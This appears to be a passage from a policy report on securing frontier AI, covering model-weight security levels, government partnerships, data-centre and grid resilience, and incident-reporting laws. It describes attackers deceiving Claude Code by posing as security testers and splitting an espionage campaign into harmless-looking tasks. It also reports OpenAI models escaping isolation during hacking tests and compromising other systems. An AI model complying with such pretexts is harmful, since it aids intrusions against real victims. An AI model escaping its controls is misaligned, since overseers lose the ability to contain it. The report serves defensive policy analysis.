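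Higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, two layers would reduce the overall chance to one in 100, and four to one in 10,000. These odds hold only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator holds the keys to all four, an attacker could get through them all by bribing that person.

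The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. One thing still lacking was a way to run a commercial model, which has to be online, under SL5's restrictions.

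Outsiders cannot easily tell where developers now stand on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that the information was "not publicly stated anywhere" and then gave a personal estimate. The speaker also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. If so, the developers concerned did not fully meet even SL2 at the time.

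Published security plans are not enough to judge how well developers protect their models. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mixture of standards, which makes their plans hard to compare. A developer's own statement that it had reached SL3 would not be enough evidence either. The Pentagon once let defence contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that contractors had not consistently put the required protections in place, and that some lacked two-step login.

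### What government can offer

A wealthy developer can hire excellent security engineers, including former spies, but it cannot search the government's files on job applicants or buy current intelligence about the people trying to steal its models.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offers developers some of this help. It directs the heads of the Departments of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", through the NSA's AI Security Center, to protect the most advanced American AI from threats including distillation. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, and the agencies had 120 days, until 3 October. They do not have to announce which companies take part.

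The AI Security Center, created in 2023, is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already gives defence contractors free threat intelligence and security tests. The memorandum suggests similar technical support for AI developers. According to Horizon, the AI Security Center also works with CAISI to evaluate models.

Intelligence is the most distinctive part of the offer. Suppose an agency learns from a secret source that foreign hackers are sending AI researchers fake conference invitations. Mitch and colleagues describe how it could write a "tearline", a short version of the intelligence that leaves out anything that would expose the source. A lead agency passes this to developers, whose security teams search their email and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names, combines the results and returns them to the intelligence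 services, which can then send more detail to the developers that found traces of the attack.

Developers may need broad assessments more than such technical warnings. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that officials share too many technical details that companies can get themselves and too little information that would help executives make decisions. A board deciding whether to pay for SL4 mainly wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service is targeting the company, which only a government is likely to know.

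Vetting would help against spies who apply for jobs and employees whom a foreign service has recruited. Mitch and colleagues describe three forms. Officials could put researchers through a full security clearance, but only American citizens qualify. They could run selected checks, for example for links to foreign intelligence, and leave the hiring decision to the company. These checks could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. The simplest form is a pass-or-fail search of government databases. A former programme that ran such searches for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. None of these checks would reliably catch a careless employee, or one who later decides to sell secrets for money.

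In a joint attack exercise, often called red-teaming, government hackers try to break in as a foreign intelligence service would. Some government teams use classified intelligence about the methods of Chinese and Russian hackers. They can also take longer than commercial testers, whose exercises typically last two or three months. CISA once spent about eight months testing one federal agency. Longer tests matter because a state attacker may wait a long time for an employee to make a mistake.

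The memorandum also mentions security research that companies cannot do alone. One candidate for such research is confidential computing, which protects weights even while a chip is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. By 2025 developers had begun to use it on AI chips, but not at the scale of the largest models. Government laboratories that need secure computers could test such equipment first and share what they learn.

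### One developer under four systems

The partnerships are voluntary, and developers have reason to buy less security than the public needs. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A new protection costs $30 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. On average, it saves the developer $10 million a year and everyone else $90 million. The total savings far exceed the price, but the developer loses money by paying for the protection. A law could require the developer to buy it, or the government could cover enough of the cost to bring the developer's share below $10 million.

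Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to change the developer's decision, drawing on seven security programmes in fields such as nuclear power and health care. A hypothetical developer has 600 employees and $2 billion in annual revenue. It has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and sells it to a federal agency, which uses it on personnel records. An engineer has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly protected research server.

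| System | Who checks | Cost of leaving the copy there | What the developer gains | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Federal inspectors and government hackers | Fines, a halt to training, public exposure | Rivals must meet the same standards | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An approved outside assessor, then a federal office | Loss of federal sales | Federal customers | Medium |
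| Industry certification | An outside auditor, then a committee of the consortium | Loss of the certificate, public exposure | A certificate to show customers and a say in the standards | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The developer, plus government hackers if it invites them | No formal penalty | Intelligence, tests and vetting without new duties | Low |

Under the first system, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The imagined developer would fall into the strictest of three tiers because its model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. An inspector who found the forgotten copy would give the company perhaps 30 days to remove it. If the company wilfully ignored the order, RAND's illustrative fines would start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day, up to 2 per cent of annual revenue. This company would reach its $40 million limit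 in six days. After that, the regulator's main remaining power would be to stop the company from training or releasing models.

A threshold based on calculations would also go out of date. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer could match today's model in two years with an eighth of the calculations. The new model would fall into the middle tier, where RAND's example does not require protection against foreign states, though its theft would be just as dangerous. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or test what models can do instead.

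Authorisation for federal use is easier to set up because it works through purchasing rules and needs no new law. However, RAND designed it as an addition to the software-security policy that the White House budget office withdrew in January 2026, so officials would now need a new basis for it. Its effect on a company also depends on how much the company wants federal business. If the imagined developer earns $60 million a year from federal sales and the required security costs $80 million, it will probably give up the sales. The top tier would require SL5 for models that handle top-secret data, but RAND had said a year earlier that nobody could achieve SL5.

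An industry consortium would know the technology best and could update its standards quickly. But its members would be writing rules for themselves, and to punish a member that broke them, they would have to embarrass it publicly. Mitch and colleagues found that industry bodies in other sectors, including the one that sets security standards for the North American power grid, rely on powers that come from government, but an AI consortium would have no such powers. Having few leading developers might help, since each would soon notice if another was cheating.

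NSPM-11 mostly follows the fourth system. The imagined developer could invite the AI Security Center to attack its network, and the testers might well find the forgotten copy in the first week. If the developer declined, the copy might stay there for years. This system helps careful companies most, even though thieves will look for companies with weak security.

RAND's ratings are judgements, because none of the four systems exists yet for AI. The best evidence from other fields supports outside inspection, whoever writes the rules. Like the defence contractors, American health-care organisations largely assessed their own data security for years, and when officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures. The independent audits that six AI companies promised at the White House in September 2026 are a step towards outside inspection, but they would add little to the fourth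 system if nobody beyond the company and its auditor saw the results and failure carried no penalty.

The case for a legal duty is strongest for the few models whose theft would do the most public harm. A company will rarely spend enough by itself to stop a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state, and certification adds little incentive to do so. For other models, certification and government help may be enough, and would spare smaller developers much of the cost.

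### Why companies and agencies hold back

Secrecy makes it hard for governments and AI developers to start working together. A company may need cleared staff and a secure room to receive classified intelligence, and those staff may be unable to tell their colleagues what they learn. Tearlines, which summarise intelligence at a lower classification, avoid much of this. The company may also not want government hackers to see its training methods. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers work openly alongside the company's defenders and both sides agree beforehand what the testers may access and who may see the results.

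Foreign staff are a harder problem, because AI research depends heavily on people born abroad. A rule that only citizens may do sensitive work could drive some of a developer's best researchers to its competitors. The damage depends on what the company is protecting. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, and vetting that many is manageable even if some of them are foreign. Hundreds of researchers may know the training methods, and vetting them all would change whom the company can hire, so it makes sense to begin with the people who have access to the weights. Database searches also produce false matches, so anyone who fails vetting should be able to see the reason, where secrecy allows, and challenge it.

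Protecting models from theft burdens both developers and governments. Strict security slows research, which is a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors. The basic measures are much less burdensome, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have many of them. Government red teams are short of staff, and the agency that vets people for security clearances already has a backlog. Taxpayers might also object to funding free security for some of the world's richest companies. One reason to fund it is that the public would bear much of the harm from a theft, but agencies could still charge large developers for tests and reserve free help for small ones.

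Companies also fear that letting the government test their defences will lead to regulation. A report listing a company's weaknesses would be useful to a regulator or to a lawyer suing the company. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. Officials could promise not to penalise a company over test results if it fixes the problems on time. The promise would have to bind every agency, because a promise from the NSA alone would do little to protect a developer if the Commerce Department could act on the same report.

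The greatest fear is government control. An agency that tests a developer's defences also learns how to get past them, and the NSA's work includes spying as well as defence. NSPM-11 adds to the worry by combining help with demands. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions, which may cover the sharing of threat intelligence, can last at most a year.

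The government can reply that the military needs to know its tools will work, and that these rules apply only to its suppliers. But a company in a dispute over a military contract could reasonably wonder whether the government would keep warning it about foreign hackers. Officials could remove that doubt by promising every leading developer the same warnings, whether or not it sells to the armed forces. A foreign state that steals a model can use it against Americans whatever the developer's relations with the Pentagon.

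## Protecting data centres

Stealing a model's weights requires the data centre to keep running while they are copied out, but an attacker can make the model unavailable just by stopping the building's power, cooling or network, perhaps without touching its computers. Equipment failures can also cause such outages, and several of the best-documented cases were accidents.

### How a data centre stops working

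A data centre takes electricity from the grid through large transformers. If the supply falters, batteries or a spinning flywheel take over at once, which gives diesel generators time to start. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the American advocacy group ARI, says that the transformers and substations are typically lightly guarded, and warns that a successful attack on one could close a data centre for months. It also says most AI data centres have backup power for only a short time.

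Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they have to shut down soon after the cooling fails. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading for about ten hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. That was an accident, but an intruder could cause a similar failure by changing the settings on the computers that run the pumps and chillers. Suppliers often maintain this equipment remotely, so a password stolen from one of them may be enough to get in.

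Server firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, is another shared weakness. Most servers contain a small management computer that can restart the machine or reinstall its software. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in firmware for these management computers that let an attacker skip the login. Several server makers used this firmware, which AMI supplied, so an operator could buy three brands and have the same flaw in all of them. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws that June. AMI had to send its fix through the server makers, and operators had to take machines out of service to install it.

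An operator can check the digital signature on firmware but can't inspect the billions of transistors in a chip. ARI also describes slower ways to attack the hardware supply, such as restricting exports of minerals like gallium or shipping chip-making materials with small impurities that ruin the chips. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can cause, though each extra supplier gives attackers another possible way in.

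Insiders can bypass many of these defences because technicians need access to do their jobs. Operators can require two people for the most sensitive work and store its records where neither person can alter them.

Network failures affect training a model and serving it differently. According to ARI, losing even 0.1 per cent of the data packets sent between machines in a cluster can stall a training run. Cutting the fibre to the outside world might not affect training at a single site, but it would stop the site from serving customers. Fibre and power lines often follow the same route, so one storm or digger can cut both.

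ARI reports that Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that Iranian state media called the targets "the enemy's technological infrastructure". This is the clearest case of a deliberate physical attack on data centres. No security standard for commercial buildings would stop a military strike. Governments can provide warnings and air defence, and operators can keep copies of data and spare computing capacity in another country if they can legally move the data there.

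### Why size and location matter

PJM runs the power grid for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. It already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). In Virginia, which has the densest cluster, data centres could use as much as 57 per cent of the state's electricity by 2030, according to *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026).

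Suppose an AI developer needs 1,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity to serve its customers and wants to keep serving them if it loses any one site. With two sites, each must be able to do all the work alone, so the developer has to build 2,000 megawatts. With five sites, any four must be able to do the work, so each needs 250 megawatts and the total is 1,250. Using five sites instead of two cuts the spare capacity from 1,000 megawatts to 250.

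Using several sites for protection works only if they fail independently. Five buildings in the same county may depend on the same lines, and a training run that needs thousands of chips to work in step is hard to move in an emergency. Backups can also fail along with the systems they protect. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down 647 public systems and destroyed a storage service for officials' files that had no backup outside the building.

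### Northern Virginia, July 2024

The power grid depends on data centres too, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects against voltage surges, failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* is the fullest public account. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards for electricity.

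Automatic switches disconnected the faulty line and, as designed, tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

Data centres' backup systems are supposed to cover such dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some data centres also count the dips, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, none of which had been disconnected by the utility's own equipment.

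Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate points of demand at 25 to 30 substations. The largest single loss was 85 megawatts, so no one site caused the problem. Each owner had chosen a sensible way to protect its own servers, but grid operators had not anticipated what would happen when so many sites reacted to the same signal. Deliberate damage to a power line could have had the same effect.

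With so much demand gone, the power stations were producing too much electricity. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and local voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, neither of which was dangerous. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that normally supports it. NERC also warned that a large block of demand reconnecting all at once can unbalance the grid in the other direction.

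### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

On 17 February 2025, roughly 40 data centres in Virginia again switched to backup power together. PJM puts the drop in demand at about 1,500 megawatts, but Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying it was 1,800 megawatts. A sudden drop of that size affects the grid much like a large nuclear power station starting up without warning.

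The largest loss so far came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another Northern Virginia line. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too, according to PJM. Demand across PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net loss of nearly 4 per cent. Operators cut generation and restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30 that the standards allow.

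The second group of disconnections is more worrying because it shows that some data centres dropping off the grid can cause others to do the same. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) attributes the loss to poor "ride-through", a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu argued that the line's protection had worked normally and that the data centres were "disconnecting too early". Wind and solar farms had caused similar trouble when their equipment was too sensitive, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

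### What grid operators need to know

Planners can predict such an event only if they know how each site will react. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) told grid companies what to ask data centre owners. Owners rarely say publicly what they refuse to share, but much of the requested information would be useful to a rival or an attacker.

| Information | Why grid planners want it | Why an owner might hold it back |
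|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest demand, and planned growth | To plan lines and power stations | It shows rivals how fast the owner or its tenant is expanding |
| Settings of batteries and protective equipment | To predict which disturbances will make the site leave | It shows an attacker the same thing |
| How fast demand can rise and fall | To keep supply in balance | It gives clues about how the site runs its work |
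| Share of power used for cooling | Motors and computers react differently to a dip | It reveals how efficient the site is |
| What the site is for, such as training AI or mining cryptocurrency | Different uses draw power in different patterns | It may reveal a tenant's plans |

The concern about security is reasonable. ARI notes that attackers can use fluctuations in a data centre's power use to infer secrets such as encryption keys. Such an attack would require far more detailed measurements than a planner needs, but a database of every site's weak points would still be a valuable target.

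Some owners may not have the answers. NERC found that how a data centre reacts to a dip depends on the controls of many different equipment vendors and on the owner's choices. A landlord may also not know what its tenant's computers are doing. The grid company then needs information from a firm it has no contract with.

The alert covers seven actions, including better computer models of data centres, tests before a new site opens, devices that record disturbances, and a direct line between control rooms. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, but they faced no penalty if they took no further action. The alert did not bind data centres, so grid companies were to include the requests for data in their conditions for connecting a site.

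NERC promised to protect confidential answers and to give federal regulators only an anonymous summary. Its public review of the July 2024 event names neither the state nor any data-centre owner. According to Blunt and Hiller, details of the February 2025 event did not appear in the press for about a year. Hiding owners' names does little harm, but other operators need to know quickly which settings failed. NERC could publish those settings without naming the owners, much as an ISAC removes the victim's name from a warning about hackers.

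### From advice to binding standards

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), relies on section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which makes NERC's standards enforceable once FERC approves them. FERC supported NERC's existing plans but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

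The August drafts would require owners to update their technical data at least every 13 months, record electrical disturbances and obey grid operators' instructions (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*). The standards passed NERC's final industry ballot by mid-October. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

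These first standards do not specify how much disturbance a data centre must ride through. NERC expects to address that in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own ride-through rules, which would take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would have at least a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had been following them.

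Both sets of rules apply only to sites of about 50 megawatts or more, and NERC's also require a connection of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In May NERC had been considering a threshold of 20 megawatts. The higher threshold exempts many smaller firms, but the average loss at each point in July 2024 was only about 25 megawatts, which shows that modest losses can add up to a large one. That average does not show how many sites would be exempt, because one site can have several such points. A better test might include smaller sites wherever many of them depend on the same lines.

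The first standards also don't cover security. Meier reports that NERC's group on large loads passed it to a separate working group. An owner could therefore supply accurate electrical data and still leave the cooling controls open to hackers.

### Legal status in Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain named data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The status brought a dedicated team of officials and priority access to help from the NCSC in an emergency, but no new legal duties for owners. Those duties come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025.

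The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, covers firms that provide data-centre services. It extends to the physical surroundings of computers, so a break-in or flood can count as an incident. It also makes senior managers responsible for overseeing security. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline for doing so.

| | Britain (bill as introduced) | EU (NIS2) | United States |
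|---|---|---|---|
| Sites or firms covered | Sites of 1 megawatt or more; 10 megawatts if only for the owner's use | Medium and large providers of data-centre services | No single category; duties depend on the owner's sector, customers and contracts |
| First report of a serious incident | 24 hours | 24 hours | No deadline specific to data centres |
| Fuller report | 72 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within a month | No deadline specific to data centres |
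| Highest fines | £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | For the most important firms, at least €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | Depends on which rules apply |

The British bill's 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines match those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If hackers shut down the cooling at a 60-megawatt data centre, the bill would also require the owner to tell customers likely to be harmed. In the United States, the owner's duty to report could depend on whether its tenants included a bank or a federal agency.

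The European NIS2 directive's definition of data-centre services excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. An AI developer that trains models in its own data centre could therefore fall outside the definition, although other parts of the directive might cover it, for example as a cloud provider. The British bill would include such a data centre if it reached 10 megawatts, which a site for training leading models easily would.

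American data centres fall under several of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, mainly information technology and communications, and ARI wants the president to create a separate sector for AI. Federal help is available but optional. Horizon says the NSA's partnerships with AI developers may extend to hardening their data centres. That could include the stricter physical and network controls that RAND recommends for model weights. Large data centres still have no general federal duty to keep out hackers, though they will have federal duties towards the grid if FERC approves NERC's standards.

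### Do designation and regulation work?

There is little direct evidence that designating data centres as critical infrastructure makes them safer. Britain did so only recently, and better access to the NCSC is hard to measure. Britain's older rules for essential services, which began in 2018, offer some guidance. A 2022 government review found that just over half of operators had updated or strengthened their policies since then. That is a modest result for four years, and stronger policies do not always reduce successful attacks.

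The Virginia events are better evidence of the limits of advice. NERC published its recommendations in January 2025, and 18 months later the grid lost two and a half times as much demand as in the first event. Data centres had grown in the meantime, so the advice may still have helped at some sites. But grid companies' responses to a later, formal set of NERC recommendations showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. Federal agencies' better record on patching by fixed deadlines also suggests that enforcement makes a difference.

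Owners object mainly to cost and legal risk. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warns data-centre developers about the burden of complying and a "substantial" risk of enforcement by FERC, which can fine a company more than $1 million a day for each violation. Texas has gone ahead with its own ride-through standard. Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the Texas standard protects the grid without slowing construction. However, Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power systems to data centres. The first sites built to the standard had also not yet opened at the time.

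The cost of ride-through will vary widely between sites. If a data centre disconnects because it counts three voltage dips, changing that setting may be cheap. A site whose equipment cannot tolerate a deep dip may have to replace it. In either case, there is a strong case for making ride-through compulsory, because a blackout would hurt millions of people who have no contract with the data centre. The case is weaker for some protections inside the building, because a large AI developer can demand them from its landlord or move elsewhere, though a hospital that uses the developer's model cannot.

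Delay is also a risk, because any site that opens before the requirements take effect may need changes later. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, wants the requirements "in place before the load comes on the system". If PJM's highest forecast is right, about three-quarters of the large computing demand it will serve in 2030 has yet to connect.

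## Reporting incidents and responding together

A vulnerability report goes first to whoever can fix the flaw. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, such as a break-in or a model acting outside its limits, and should reach other likely victims, investigators and anyone who can cut the attacker off. In the log library example, the volunteer should get a vulnerability report about the missing length check, and the data centre's customers and the authorities should get an incident report about the strange night-time traffic.

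Keeping a software flaw secret can protect users while the maker writes a patch, but staying silent about an ongoing intrusion gives the intruder more time. Victims therefore have to report attacks before they fully understand them, and early reports often contain mistakes.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

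A person chose each target. The attackers' software then split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to copies of Claude. The attackers pretended that a security firm was testing a client's defences. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Some of the passwords Claude reported did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

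The pretence worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. At the peak of the activity, the model carried out several operations a second, which no human user could do. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", told industry partners and coordinated with authorities it has not named. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

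Banning the attackers' accounts could not remove them from networks they had already entered. In one case the model created a hidden user account on a victim's system, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. The private warnings were the most urgent part of the response because they allowed victims to close any hidden accounts, replace stolen passwords and look for other traces of the attack.

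Other AI developers could search their own records for users posing as security testers and for streams of small tasks sent faster than a person could send them. Only they could do this, since Anthropic sees only how people use Claude. An ordinary company could do less with the public account, which lists no internet addresses or file fingerprints to block. Such details might not have helped for long, because the attackers mostly used common open-source tools. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods, which defenders use to check what they can detect. MITRE describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's claim of state sponsorship, for which the company published no evidence.

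### Who must report, and how fast

Anthropic chose to publish its account. The rules below would compel some reports, though they differ over whose incidents count.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Critical-infrastructure operators, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
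| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Duty since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

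Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the SolarWinds campaign and the attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline had raised doubts about relying on voluntary reports. The law left CISA to define who must report and which incidents they must report. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and sent a draft to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) explains that until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

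Suppose a bank's engineers conclude at noon on a Monday that an intruder has used the bank's AI agent to disrupt its payment system. Under CIRCIA the bank would have until noon on Thursday to tell CISA. If it paid a ransom at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment by 6 p.m. on Wednesday. It could send further details later.

The proposed rule covers any organisation in the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, as well as some smaller ones. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* puts the expected total at 316,244 organisations. An incident must be reported if it causes a substantial loss of data or service, seriously affects safety, significantly disrupts operations or comes through a significant compromise of a supplier. A large AI developer would probably be covered as an information technology company, but only for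 attacks on itself. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the organisations that the attackers broke into would have had to report.

Companies told CISA at public meetings in June that such a broad rule would overwhelm it with trivial reports. If one in 20 covered organisations sent one report a year, CISA would receive about 43 a day. Companies also objected to reporting the same incident to several agencies. Fein, Skeath and Leslie note in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that CIRCIA excuses a company that has sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency, but that the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Federal News Network (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026) that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting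 the final rule into existing requirements. The draft is not public, so outsiders cannot check this.

California's law is about AI itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
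- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The espionage campaign would probably not have qualified even if the law had been in force. Nobody stole Claude's weights, there is no sign of harm on that scale, and the attackers deceived Claude, which did not itself deceive Anthropic. More surprisingly, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied its best model unless the theft caused death or injury, by which time a warning would be of little use.

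An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is harder to classify. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal hacking tests and compromised some of the company's research systems and some belonging to Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. OpenAI could argue that the tests were meant to elicit hacking. A regulator could reply that the tests were not meant to elicit an attack on another company, but the regulator would still have to show that the models had used deception. The state's first annual report on such incidents is due on 1 January 2027, so the public does not yet know how developers interpret the definition.

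New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets the deadline for an initial report by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, a case that California leaves out. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the AI Act in another way.

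### What the AI task force wants

In October 2026 the leaders of the federal AI task force told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence official and a vice chair of the task force, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

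This demand goes well beyond California's law, but the task force adopted no rule to support it at its first meeting, on 15 October. That meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Officials can still pressure developers in other ways, as the June export controls on Anthropic showed.

Reporting rules will need to define "jailbreak". Users constantly try to get around a popular chatbot's safeguards, and most successes are harmless. If developers had to report them all, officials would struggle to find the few that mattered. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners proposed after the June dispute could provide a threshold. For example, developers might have to give prompt notice only of jailbreaks that add real ability beyond existing tools.

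On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. Members also discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents. They adopted no rules or new legal protections. Such protections may require legislation from Congress because, even if officials promise not to penalise a company, they cannot stop its customers from suing.

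Operators may not know whether an attack involved AI, so it would be simpler to ask them to report all serious attacks and leave the government and AI developers to work out which ones did.

### How a joint response should run

CISA's January 2025 *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* came out of two exercises that its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran in 2024. In June, officials and companies met at a Microsoft office in Virginia to work through an imagined attack on an AI system. The September exercise, held at the AI company Scale AI in San Francisco, dealt with an attack on AI in financial services. About 150 people from government, industry and other countries helped develop the playbook.

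Suppose an AI developer discovers that an intruder in a rented data centre has been changing its model's answers. Using the playbook's checklist, the developer tells CISA what happened, how it found out, which systems are affected and what traces the intruder left. It also marks how widely CISA may share the information. CISA checks the report, compares it with what other companies and agencies know, and passes on the useful parts without the developer's name. If the threat is serious, CISA brings the affected parties together to divide the work. The data-centre operator might preserve its records while the developer looks for other altered answers, the FBI investigates and CISA drafts a public warning.

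The playbook is voluntary, so CISA cannot use it to settle disagreements over issues such as whether to disconnect the servers. That will probably depend on the contract between the operator and the developer.

It is unclear whether anyone still uses the playbook. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign does not mention it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told CISA to add AI to its general incident-response playbooks. CISA is now expanding those general playbooks with industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed incident form. It uses MITRE's ATT&CK terms, which should make it easier to recognise when separate victims are describing the same campaign.

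### The Conficker Working Group

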